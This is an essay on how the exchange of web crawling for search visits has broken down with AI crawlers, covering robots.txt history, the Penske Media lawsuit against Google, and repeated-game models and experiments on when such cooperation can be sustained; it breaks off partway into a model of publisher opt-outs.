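# How the exchange between websites and AI developers breaks down, and when it can be rebuilt

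## How web crawling became an exchange of access for visits

A web crawler is a program that automatically copies web pages and follows their links to find more. Search engines depend on crawlers because an engine can list only pages it has already found and indexed. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies also use crawlers, both to collect text for training language models and to fetch current pages for answering users' questions.

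For most of the web's history, site owners let search crawlers in because search engines sent readers back. AI developers copy the same pages but send back few readers or none, and many sites now refuse their crawlers. If this continues, publishers and volunteers will have less reason to put work on the open web, and everyone who uses it, including AI developers, will have less to draw on. Whether the two sides can agree on new terms depends partly on what the old terms were, and people disagree about whether site owners and search engines ever had any.

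### A request that nobody enforces

In the early 1990s crawlers, then usually called robots, often caused problems for people who ran servers. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes robots that swamped servers with rapid requests, fetched the same files repeatedly, or ran scripts with side effects, such as voting. Martijn Koster, a webmaster who had had trouble with robots on his own site, proposed that each site keep a text file listing the parts that robots should not visit. The members of a mailing list for robot authors agreed on a format by 30 June 1994. According to *Robots.txt*, a 2024 history by David Pierce of The Verge, they also dropped the file's original name, RobotsNotWanted.txt. A few days later Koster (1994) announced the format in *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* and reported that the operators of most active robots had already adopted it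 or promised to.

The file sits at the same address on every site, /robots.txt, and a well-behaved crawler reads it before it fetches other pages. A short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Here the owner asks a crawler named ExampleBot to fetch nothing, and asks every other crawler to stay out of the drafts folder. Where the owner has written no rule, a crawler may go ahead. Under the 1994 text, robots that find an empty file "will consider themselves welcome". This default mattered little while nearly all site owners wanted search engines to find them.

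The file works only if a crawler's operator chooses to read it, gives the crawler an honest name, and obeys. The 1994 document describes the scheme as "not enforced by anybody", and no standards body adopted it in its first 25 years. About half a billion websites relied on it by the time Google published *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). Google, Koster and others then sent a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The IETF issued it as RFC 9309 in September 2022.

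The new text mostly settled cases that operators had handled in different ways. If a server error keeps a crawler from reading the file, for instance, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. If two rules conflict, the longer, more specific one applies, so an owner can close a folder and still open one page inside it. The file still does not control access. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022) notes that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises owners who want real protection to use something like a password. Anyone can read robots.txt, so listing a private folder there reveals that it exists.

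The format also lets site owners specify only where a crawler may go, not what its operator may do with the copy afterwards. Nobody had much reason to notice this limit in 1994. Under RFC 9309, an owner cannot write "index this page but do not train a model on it". The closest option is to block one crawler by name and allow another, which works only if the operator uses different names for different purposes.

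### What each side gave and got

Websites let search engines copy their pages and used their own server capacity to deliver them. In return, the engines listed the pages, and some people who saw the listings clicked through to the sites. Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, a mathematical study of publishers and AI search, calls this exchange an "implicit contract" that financed decades of online writing.

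Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) lists advertising, subscriptions, and the pleasure of knowing that somebody reads your work as the benefits of a visit. For many volunteers and hobbyists, that pleasure was the only benefit. Cloudflare also says that a search crawler would scan a site's content at most a couple of times for each visitor the search engine sent. This is plausible, though Cloudflare has a stake in the argument because it carries traffic for more than a fifth of web domains and sells tools for blocking crawlers. Google had its own reason to want sites to have visitors, since it also built a business placing advertisements on other people's sites.

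Penske Media's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against Google, describes what this meant for a large publisher. Penske owns publications including Variety, Rolling Stone and Billboard, and employs nearly 800 people in publishing. "Almost all" of its visits from search come through Google. Those visits bring in revenue from advertising, subscriptions and sales commissions, which Penske spends on more articles. Google paid nothing for the pages it indexed, and earned $146 billion in advertising revenue in 2021.

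Websites and search engines never signed a contract for this exchange, but it lasted because each side kept needing something from the other. Search engines had to return for new pages because an index goes stale, and sites needed new readers every day. Each side could also see roughly what the other was doing. A site's server logs recorded visits from crawlers that identified themselves and from readers who followed a link on a search page. An owner who disliked the terms could opt out by adding two lines to robots.txt. Search engines lost little by respecting that choice, because few owners made it.

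But losing one site would have little effect on Google, while a site that left Google would lose most of the people who might have found it by searching. A US court found in 2024 that Google held 89.2% of the market for general search and had kept its monopoly unlawfully. So sites joined because both sides benefited, but by the 2020s many of them also had no real alternative.

### What AI changed

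A developer that trains a model on a page can get lasting use from a single copy. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the text, and those adjustments remain even if the page's owner later disallows crawling in robots.txt. The model's answers usually don't link to their sources either, because each answer blends what the model learned from an enormous number of pages, with no record of which page supplied what. Developers do return for newer text, so an owner who refuses access now can still withhold that text, but not the pages already copied.

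AI answers also changed the exchange. A chatbot or search engine can now read several pages when someone asks a question and write a reply. It may cite those pages, but a reader who already has the answer has less reason to open them. Google added such answers to its search engine with AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its list of results. Microsoft, which also runs a search engine, has described the old arrangement as an implicit exchange of value. In a passage that Penske quotes, Microsoft conceded that this arrangement "does not translate cleanly to an AI-first world".

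A site owner therefore has to know why a crawler has come. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare post of July 2026, sort crawlers by what the operator does with the page. Their scheme gives four kinds that matter here:

- A search crawler fetches pages in advance to build a search index. The owner can reasonably hope for visits.
- A training crawler fetches pages to train AI models. OpenAI's GPTBot is the best known, and it brings no visits by itself.
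- An agent fetcher fetches a page at the moment a user asks an AI system something. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User is an example. A person is often waiting for the result, but that person may never see the page.
- A mixed-use crawler collects pages for search and AI uses together. Lee and Becker put Google's Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot in this class.

Once crawlers had separate names for separate purposes, owners could refuse a particular use of their pages by blocking the crawler for it in robots.txt, which the file's designers had not planned. The large developers introduced their first such controls in 2023, when OpenAI published the name GPTBot in August and Google published Google-Extended in September. An owner who writes "Google-Extended" in robots.txt is asking Google not to train its chatbot models on the page. No crawler has that name, and Googlebot still fetches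 the page. The request did not cover AI features inside search, which Google treated as part of search. Developers had already been training on web text for years when the two controls appeared.

An owner who blocks a mixed-use crawler loses the site's place in search, but one who admits it lets the pages feed answers that may keep readers from visiting. Penske cites a remark by the chief executive of People Inc., a magazine publisher: "if we block them, we then block search also". Lee and Becker call this a "Faustian bargain" for small sites, which need search most because they are little known. They add that owners can easily refuse a newcomer's honestly named training crawler but not an established search company's crawler, so the newcomer has a reason to disguise its own.

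Publishers now have somewhat more choice. Search Engine Journal reports that they can opt out of AI Overviews and of AI Mode, Google's conversational search, though they then lose whatever visits those features send. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the four developers backed a single opt-out from training. Neither step fully solves the problem, because when a publisher withholds its pages from a summary, Google can still write the summary from a rival's pages and show it in the same place.

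### Was there ever a bargain?

Penske's suit brought the two readings into direct conflict. Site owners say that a deal can exist without a signature. They say they opened their pages and paid for servers and reporters because visitors came back, and that this went on for decades with both sides fully aware of it. Penske Media says Google itself recognized a "fundamental fair exchange" of crawling for links and told publishers it would reward good content with traffic. On this reading, Google has changed what publishers get in return but still takes their pages, now also for products that compete with them, and a publisher that objects disappears from search.

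Penske's best evidence that this is compulsion is that AI companies without a dominant search engine have paid publishers as much as "tens of millions" for licences to similar material, while Google pays nothing. The comparison is telling, but it comes from Penske's own filing, at a stage when the court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

The complaint is different against a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which had no search engine when it began to crawl and so had no old terms to break. Owners had left their pages accessible because search engines sent them readers, and they object that the newcomers took this access without accepting the obligation to send readers in return. Nielsen (2024), in *The text file that runs the internet*, quotes Pierce, who summarizes the feeling as "all take and no give".

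A developer can reply that websites never made visits a condition of access. Anyone may read a page that has no password, learn from it, and write something that competes with it, and nobody has thought that such a reader owes the author a visit. Koster and other people who wrote crawlers created robots.txt to protect servers from overload, and they made access the default. Some people with no AI product to defend also oppose making its entries binding. *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a message to an IETF mailing list on AI controls, comes from someone who ran the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, and who was involved when robots.txt began. A binding rule aimed at AI developers could also apply to an archive.

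This argument is strong for pages that developers copied before 2023, when few owners realized they might want to object. It is much weaker where the owner has written a refusal. A developer who relies on the convention that silence means permission can hardly ignore a "Disallow" line, which means refusal under the same convention.

Developers add that the public gains. A Google spokesperson told Columbia Journalism Review that people find search more helpful with AI Overviews and use it more, and that Google still sends "billions of clicks" to websites every day. In a January 2026 filing quoted by PYMNTS, Google objected that Penske wanted search "frozen in time", with users forced to "speculatively visit websites". Google is partly right, because the click that paid the publisher was often a chore for the reader, who opened several pages to find one fact. But readers benefit only as long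 as somebody keeps writing the pages, and a worldwide total of clicks doesn't show whether a particular site still gets enough of them to pay for that writing.

Google's last argument is that it never promised visits and does not guarantee them to anyone. According to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit*, Google's motion centres on the principle that a company ordinarily has no duty to deal on another party's preferred terms. Penske answered that Google's only duty was to show links in a way that brings clicks, and that nobody expected it to force users to click. In a later filing, summarised in MLex's *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims* (2026), Google mocked the idea of "some unspoken, unwritten 'bargain'" that would forbid it to improve its product.

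Judge Amit Mehta, who had also made the 2024 monopoly finding, dismissed the suit against Google on 30 September 2026. He wrote that Penske had shown an expectation of traffic, "but an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). According to posts by the head of a publishers' trade association, reported by Search Engine Journal, Mehta had said of the situation at an earlier hearing that it "all seems really unfair".

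Those two remarks are compatible, and together they are probably close to the truth. Google has the better case on whether it made a promise, since Penske points to no amount of traffic that Google ever committed to sending. But the word "unspoken" is harder to accept if Google did talk of a fair exchange. People can also build a business on an expectation for thirty years without a contract, as long as the other side still benefits from meeting it. A search engine that needed fresh pages and had links to offer usually did. An AI developer has less reason to meet that expectation if it already has a copy of the pages, or if its product answers the question directly.

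## What repeated games require for an exchange to last

Websites and search engines kept up their exchange for decades without an enforceable contract. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation. Two parties who would cheat each other in a single meeting may deal fairly if they expect to keep meeting, because whoever cheats loses the other's future cooperation. This works only under certain conditions, and AI has changed several of the quantities they depend on.

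### From one round to many

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, which means taking advantage of the other. One player's payoffs might be:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who see this will both defect and get 1 each, though they would have had 3 each if both had cooperated. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because neither loses anything by breaking a promise.

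If the same two players keep meeting, defecting can lower a player's later payoffs. Game theorists use the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1, to describe how much later rounds matter to a player. A player with a δ of 0.9 values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. δ reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round, so a start-up that may run out of money within a year has a low δ even if its founders are patient.

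Suppose both players use grim trigger: they cooperate until the other side defects, and then defect forever. Let R be the reward for joint cooperation (3 here), T the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), and P the punishment payoff when both defect (1). A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

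T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the gain from cheating once, and the denominator is the drop from the temptation payoff to the punishment payoff. With these numbers, the minimum δ for cooperation is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. A player with a δ of 0.9 values endless cooperation at 30 and defection at 14. At a δ of 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25, so the player cheats.

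The argument needs an open-ended future. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it, so they have nothing to lose in the round before it either, and so on back to the start. The argument also needs a threat that the injured player would really carry out. Grim trigger provides one in the prisoner's dilemma, because against someone who will always defect, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Game theorists call a set of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player could gain by changing course at any point, including after somebody has cheated.

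### What patience makes possible

Grim trigger is one of a great many equilibria. Under the folk theorem, roughly, players who are patient enough can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than the other could hold them down to. In the example, the players could settle on 3 each. They could also settle on an arrangement in which one player defects every second round and averages 4, while the other accepts an average of 1.5 because the alternative is 1.

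Defecting forever is an equilibrium too, however patient the players are. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that the folk theorem therefore does not predict that cooperation will occur. It doesn't predict fair terms either. A search engine might send a site a thousand visitors a day or only a hundred, and either arrangement may be an equilibrium as long as the site would do worse outside search. The terms could therefore get worse for site owners for years without the exchange breaking down.

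Economists have used laboratory experiments to find out which equilibrium people reach. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 undergraduates at New York University play a prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the pair would play again, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The chance of another round, which serves as δ, was 1/2 in some sessions and 3/4 in others. T was always 50 points and P was 25, while R was 32, 40 or 48. When a game ended, the students got new partners and started again, between 23 and 77 times in all.

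| Chance of another round | R | δ needed | Trust needed | Students who cooperated in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | never enough | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

The "δ needed" column is calculated from the grim-trigger formula. "Trust needed" is the probability a student must assign to the partner playing grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for cooperating to be the better choice.

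Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, students learned to defect. Their cooperation rate fell from 29% in games that began in the first ten rounds of a session to about 6% after 110 rounds. With a 3/4 chance of another round and a reward of 32, the students were just patient enough to meet the formula, but only a quarter of them cooperated. The trust column matches their behaviour much better than the formula does.

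The same pattern holds across laboratories. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. By their seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round if the game allowed cooperation as an equilibrium, compared with 14% if it did not. Cooperation was high only where a player with serious doubts about the partner would still gain by cooperating.

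The grim-trigger formula leaves out the cause of those doubts, which is the loss a player takes by cooperating with someone who defects. In the example above, that player gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by also defecting. If the other side is as likely to be a constant defector as a grim-trigger player, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Website owners have good reason to worry about this loss, because they cannot take back a page that a developer has copied for training. An owner may therefore sensibly refuse a crawler even where a lasting exchange was possible.

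### A crawling game

With a small change, the prisoner's dilemma can describe crawling. This illustration uses invented numbers and does not come from a published model. In each round, a developer copies a site's new pages and gains v. It can return value to the site, for instance by sending visitors or paying a fee, which reduces its gain by c. If it takes the pages and returns nothing, the site refuses it access from the next round on, and the developer then gets s per round.

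So T is v, R is v − c, and P is s. Putting these into the grim-trigger formula gives the condition for returning value:

δ ≥ c / (v − s).

If access is worth 10 and returning value costs 2, everything depends on s:

| Value after refusal (s) | δ needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.67 |
| 7.5 | 0.80 |
| 8 or more | no δ is enough |

At s = 8, the developer nets 8 whether it deals fairly or the site shuts it out, so the site has nothing left to threaten it with. Even if the developer valued future payoffs as much as present ones, it would have no reason to return anything.

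Stored copies are the most obvious thing that raises s. A developer that has already trained on an encyclopaedia article loses little when the site refuses it, because the article changes slowly. A stored copy of yesterday's football results soon loses its value, so a site that keeps publishing new material still has something to withhold. Suppose a stored copy is worth 8 in the first round after refusal. If it kept that value, no amount of patience would be enough to sustain the exchange. If its value instead halves in each later round, the patience required is only about 0.46.

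Substitutes also raise s. If twenty sites carry the same pancake recipe and one refuses, the developer loses almost nothing, but if all twenty refuse, s may drop close to zero. The recipe sites could therefore bargain together, but not alone. A local paper with the only reporter at a council meeting is in a stronger position to bargain, at least until someone else rewrites its story on an open page.

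The condition also assumes that a website's refusal keeps the crawler out. An entry in robots.txt is only a request, and a developer that ignores it keeps the full 10. A developer that buys the pages from a third party that ignored it keeps 10 minus the price. To enforce its refusal, the website may have to block the crawler at the network level.

AI developers also give up more than search engines did when they return value to websites, so c is higher. A traditional search engine offered its users a list of links, so sending people to websites was a by-product of its business and c was small. Its index also went stale quickly, which kept s low. With c = 0.5 and s = 1, the bar is about 0.06, and almost any company would clear it. An AI answer is meant to save the user a visit, so a developer that sends the user away gives up some of what makes its product attractive. With c = 2 and s = 7,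 the bar is 0.67.

### When a threat to block is believable

The threat of blocking can sustain the exchange only if the site would carry it out. Let k be what the site loses per round when a developer crawls it and returns nothing, through server costs and readers who got their answer elsewhere. Let L be what it loses per round by blocking. Permanent blocking is a credible threat only if L is smaller than k. If k is 3 and L is 1, an owner who has been cheated will block. If L is 20 instead, the owner will leave the site open, and a developer that can work this out has no reason to return anything.

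L is large for mixed-use crawlers because a site that blocks one also loses its visits from search. L should be much smaller for training crawlers, but traffic studies are needed to measure how much smaller.

Substitutes weaken the site's position here too. If the developer can write the same answer from a rival's page, readers stay away whether or not the site blocks the developer. Blocking then recovers only part of k, perhaps no more than the server costs, and L has to be smaller than that part. A site with replaceable pages therefore poses a weak threat when it threatens to block, and it has little reason to follow through.

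A site can sometimes gain by blocking at a loss for a while if it expects better terms afterwards, as workers do when they strike. But strikers need savings and other workers to strike with them, and a developer that knows a site will run out of money first can wait.

### Noticing that the other side has cheated

Players in the textbook game see each other's moves. Website owners see only some of what an AI developer does, because their server logs don't record how the developer uses a page after copying it.

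This can be added to the crawling game. Suppose the site notices an unreturned crawl only with probability q in each round, and the developer goes on taking until it is caught. The condition becomes

δ ≥ c / (c + q(v − c − s)).

If detection is certain (q = 1), this condition is the same as before. If the site notices only one time in four (q = 0.25), the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.50 at s = 0, and from 0.67 to 0.89 at s = 7.

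Owners can also suspect cheating when there is none. Visits from a search engine may fall because the company has put an answer above the links, or because fewer people search in August. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in 1984 for firms that secretly agree to limit production. In their model, which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe in their survey, each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, and a low price can result from either cheating or weak demand. The firms can still cooperate, but they must sometimes punish each other after a low price, even when they all understand that nobody has cheated, because otherwise a firm could cheat without being punished.

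Grim trigger is a poor strategy under these conditions because one unlucky month ends the exchange for good. Fudenberg and colleagues tested what people do instead by having 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In the main treatments, the computer switched a player's choice to its opposite one time in eight. The partner saw the resulting move but not the intended one. Participants cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time when the payoffs allowed a cooperative equilibrium, and 32% of the time when they did not.

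They were also slow to retaliate. After a partner's first defection, they cooperated again in 63% to 77% of cases, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections in a row before punishing. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

People can cope with noise when both see the same noisy record, but it is harder when each side has private information, as a site and a developer do. The 2016 survey covers only three experiments on this, and they disagree somewhat. In one, by Matsushima and Toyama, each player got a private signal of the other's move. In the first round, 78% cooperated when the signal was right nine times in ten. When it was right six times in ten, 44% did, which is about what one would expect from people who meet only once.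 Feinberg and Snyder sometimes altered players' payoffs so that a partner who had cooperated seemed not to have. Cooperation was 68% when they revealed the alterations afterwards and 21% when they didn't, but only 16 people took part. The experiments suggest that reliable records of what crawlers fetch and what comes back could help an exchange a good deal, even if nothing else changed.

### The temptation to settle

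Another weakness of permanent punishment is that it hurts both sides. Once a site has blocked a developer, both could usually gain by resuming the exchange. A developer that expects this has less to fear from cheating. Theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the players would not want to negotiate their way out of its punishments.

The crawling game gives some idea of how short a punishment can be. Suppose the site blocks the developer for n rounds and then lets it back in on the old terms. The developer gains c by cheating and loses v − c − s in each blocked round. With s = 0, blocking for one round is enough to deter any developer whose δ is at least 0.25. With s = 7, one or two rounds are never enough, and three rounds are enough only if δ is at least about 0.81. Sites whose pages are hard to replace can therefore let the developer back in quickly, while sites with replaceable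 pages would have to keep blocking for a long time, which they are often the least able to do.

People do not seem to follow the theory of renegotiation closely. The survey reports an experiment by Embrey and colleagues in which the theory favoured a moderate level of effort, since players would renegotiate to avoid all but mild punishments. Participants rarely chose that level and instead cooperated fully or not at all. But when the theory favoured short punishments, participants who cooperated were more likely to use forgiving strategies.

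A settlement can set new terms instead of restoring the old ones. A publisher that blocks a developer and then sells it a licence has renegotiated, and may end up better off than before. But if a cheap settlement is always available, the developer does best to take the content first and pay for it later.

### One developer and thousands of strangers

A developer crawls millions of sites rather than dealing repeatedly with one, so it could take from each site until it was refused and then move on to the next. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study players who can leave a partner at any time and start again with someone who can't check their history. Ordinary trigger strategies fail in this setting because a defector can leave before the punishment begins.

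One way to deter players from cheating and then finding a new partner is to make every new relationship start badly. In one example, full cooperation gives each player a payoff of 8 per round, but new partners get only 1 in the first round and 2 in the second. A player who cheats in the second round and leaves gets 1 and then 11, an average of 6, before starting again at 1. A patient enough player does better by staying. A website could do something similar by giving an unknown crawler a few pages, slowly, and more once it receives visits or payments in return. Honest newcomers would face the same slow start, which would give them one more reason to disguise their crawlers.

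Sites can instead punish defectors on each other's behalf. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that this can work even among anonymous players who see only their own games. Each player who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, and the defection spreads until it reaches whoever started it. If the group is small enough, fear of this outcome keeps everyone cooperating.

In practice, cooperation rarely lasts when people keep changing partners. Duffy and Ochs, whose results the survey reanalyses, put people in groups of 6 or 14 and shuffled the pairs after every round, with a 90% chance of another round. Cooperation soon fell to the level expected among people who meet only once. Camera and Casari found more cooperation in groups of four, especially when players could see who had done what. In that version, 89% of players cooperated in the second round with a new partner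 who had cooperated with somebody else in the first, and 62% cooperated with one who had defected against somebody else. Players reacted more strongly to how they had been treated themselves. 96% cooperated again with a partner who had just cooperated with them, and 40% cooperated again with one who had just defected against them.

Cooperation is harder to sustain among websites because they are a very large group of strangers. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) emphasizes that cooperation in large groups depends on how people interact, what information they have, and which rewards and punishments they can use. Websites do not have to rely on rumour for their information. If a crawler gives its real name, a company that protects many sites can record what it does and block it on all of them at once, so that thousands of owners act almost like a single player. This does not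 work if the crawler uses a false name.

Collusion between peer reviewers depends on records in the same way. At large computer science conferences, some reviewers who have never met agree on social media to review each other's papers and give inflated scores. Xing and Brian (2026) model such a deal in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* and find that it breaks down if it happens only once. Writing the inflated review brings a reviewer only effort and risk, because the partner decides separately what to write about the reviewer's own paper. A developer that already holds a page is in a similar position when it decides whether to send the author a reader.

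The reviewers' deal can last because authors see the reviews they get, deadlines recur every few months, and the recruiting group remembers who kept their word. Xing and Brian also find a limit like the one at s = 8. Once conferences detect inflated reviews often enough, the deal cannot last at any discount factor. They add that randomly assigning reviewers would make it harder for the partners to check on each other, since a partner who never asked for the paper looks the same as one who asked and didn't get it. Sites have a similar problem when visits fall and they can't tell whether the developer or chance is the cause.

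### Who pays to punish?

A site that blocks a developer as punishment bears L itself, but if the developer then offers better terms, every site benefits. So each owner would prefer that others do the blocking.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people will pay to punish others when they have nothing to gain by it. They put 112 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Each token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the giver lost 0.6. In half the rounds, students could also see what each member had contributed and pay to cut another member's earnings. One punishment point cost a token and removed a tenth of the target's earnings, and further points cost more.

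Everyone knew that each condition would last ten rounds, so purely selfish players should have contributed nothing and punished nobody. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

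Students punished others more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's average, and contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible. The study attributes the punishment largely to anger. Website owners who feel that AI developers take without giving may block them out of similar anger, even at a loss. An estimate of how many sites will refuse could therefore be too low if it considers only their likely gains and losses.

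Such refusals may not achieve anything. The students could punish the person responsible, and three of them together could wipe out a free rider's earnings. But a site that blocks a developer withholds only its own pages, and the owner often can't tell how much the developer will miss them.

Without effective punishment, cooperation tends to decline. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the usual decline in contributions to people who will give if others do, but want to give slightly less than the others. Contributions can therefore fall even in a group with no committed cheats. What AI developers return to websites could fall in the same way if each developer aims to return slightly less than its competitors.

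### A broken deal or a different game

Two different failures can look the same in a site's server logs, because in both cases the crawler keeps coming after the visitors have stopped. In a plain defection, the payoffs haven't changed, and the developer would still do better in the long run by returning value. It cheated because it was impatient or thought nobody would notice. Sites can respond by improving their records, blocking the developer for a time and then letting it back in.

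If s now exceeds v − c, there is no cooperative equilibrium to return to. The developer does better under a block than it would by dealing fairly, so it can accept the block and carry on. Patience, forgiveness and appeals to the old understanding won't help the sites. Someone has to change the payoffs. A court could make stored copies expensive to use, sites could refuse together so that substitutes disappear, or a cheap payment system could lower c.

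The survey describes an experiment by Fréchette and Yuksel that isolates the effect of changed payoffs. They kept the chance of another round at 0.75 but altered the payoffs partway through, so that steady joint cooperation was no longer an equilibrium. The same people, with the same history, quickly began cooperating much less. In a study by Rojas, players acting as rival sellers colluded less when they learned that demand would be high and cheating would pay more. They colluded again when demand fell, so cooperation lost to a change in payoffs can return if somebody reverses the cause of that change.

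A change in the game seems to explain more of websites' loss of visits than the broken deal that Penske Media alleges in its case against Google. OpenAI had no earlier understanding with websites to break, yet it has ended up doing much the same as Google.

The threat of blocking also probably never did much to make Google keep its side of the exchange. Few sites could do without its search results, so L was very large. Google probably sent visitors mainly because links were its product, and sites could rely on that only until Google had something else to offer. If so, appealing to Google's past behaviour will not be enough to restore the visits.

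### How far students can stand in for companies

Most of these experiments used students playing for small sums, with participants in the New York experiment earning about $26 on average. Even if companies are more calculating than students, the difference may matter less than it seems. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the survey found no robust link between cooperation and a player's altruism, economic training, gender or attitude to risk. Students seemed to cooperate mainly because they expected to earn more by doing so, which is also how one would expect a company to decide. In an experiment of this kind by Bigoni and colleagues, university staff cooperated less than students, but still more than one would expect from people who meet only once.

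A bigger problem is that the students in the New York experiment played a different game from publishers and AI developers. The students knew every payoff and the exact chance of another round. They also practised dozens of times, and without practice the chance of another round made little difference to what they did. A publisher has to guess what its pages are worth to a developer, and it may negotiate over AI only once or twice. The students were also equals, whereas Google would hardly notice if a small forum left.

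Companies can also sign contracts, sue, or pay someone to monitor crawlers, which the students could not do. The experiments are therefore good evidence that cooperation rises when the future matters more, when cheating is easier to see, and when trusting the wrong partner does less harm, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to the web.

### What to look for in the evidence

Nobody can observe v, s or δ directly, but each condition for a lasting exchange has consequences that researchers can measure.

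- Refusal must cost the developer something. If it does, AI models or answers should get worse without the refusing sites' pages, or developers should be willing to pay for access. A licence fee is useful evidence here, because a developer that has other options will pay no more than v − s. Part of a fee may buy protection from lawsuits, though, so it can overstate the value of the pages.
- Refusal must work. Crawlers should stay away after a site says no, and the same pages should not reach the developer through someone else.
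- Developers must need to come back. Frequent visits to fresh pages suggest that stored copies lose their value. A single large harvest suggests that they don't.
- Blocking must cost the site less than it saves. Comparing the traffic of sites that block with that of similar sites that don't can show this, provided the study separates training crawlers from mixed-use ones.
- Sites must be able to see what they get in return. This depends on honest crawler names and on reliable counts of pages fetched and visits sent.
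- Enough sites with similar pages must refuse together. A high overall share of refusals means little if every topic still has one good site that stays open.

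## Models of publishers whose pages feed AI answers

The crawling game above assumes that a site's pages already exist. But someone has to keep writing them, and a site with fewer visitors has less money to pay writers. Researchers have built several models in which publishers decide how much to produce and whether to let AI companies use it. Most predict less or worse writing on the open web unless AI companies give publishers something in return. One predicts an improvement because it assumes different motives for writing than the others do.

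### Why the best publishers leave first

Peyronnet treats the pages open to crawlers as a commons, a resource that anyone can use and nobody has to maintain. Each publisher has a quality θ between 0 and 1. An AI search engine answers questions from the open pages and keeps a share e of their value, called the extraction rate. The engine sends every reader to the source if e = 0, like a traditional search engine, and sends nobody if e = 1, because it answers everything itself.

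A publisher that stays open earns

r(1 − e)θ,

where r is the income from search visits per unit of quality when the engine keeps nothing. A publisher that closes its site to the engine earns

ωθ − κ.

Here ω is the income per unit of quality from alternatives such as subscriptions and licences, and κ is a fixed cost of closing. Peyronnet assumes that κ < ω < r, so search visits earn more than the alternatives until the engine keeps too many of them.

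Suppose r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.2. The best publisher, with θ = 1, would earn 0.4 if it closed. It earns 1 − e if it stays open, so it closes once e passes 0.6. This is the opt-out threshold, and the general formula is

e_out = 1 − (ω − κ)/r.

A publisher of quality 0.25 stays open at e = 0.8. It earns only 0.05 by doing so, but closing would lose it money (0.6 × 0.25 − 0.2 = −0.05). The income from closing rises with quality while the cost stays the same, so the best publishers close first. Above the threshold, every publisher with a quality above κ / (ω − r(1 − e)) closes. At e = 0.8 this cutoff is 0.5, so if quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better half of publishers has closed and the mean quality of open sites has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

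No publisher closes its pages before e reaches 0.6, although subscriptions pay better per unit of quality from e = 0.4. Between those two rates, the gain from closing does not cover its cost, κ. The number of refusals can therefore stay flat while publishers lose up to 60% of their search income.

### How the open web shrinks

Let N be the amount of usable content on the open web and K the most that readers' attention and the supply of topics could support. Peyronnet describes the change in N over time as

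dN/dt = n(e) · N · (1 − N/K) − λ(e) · N.

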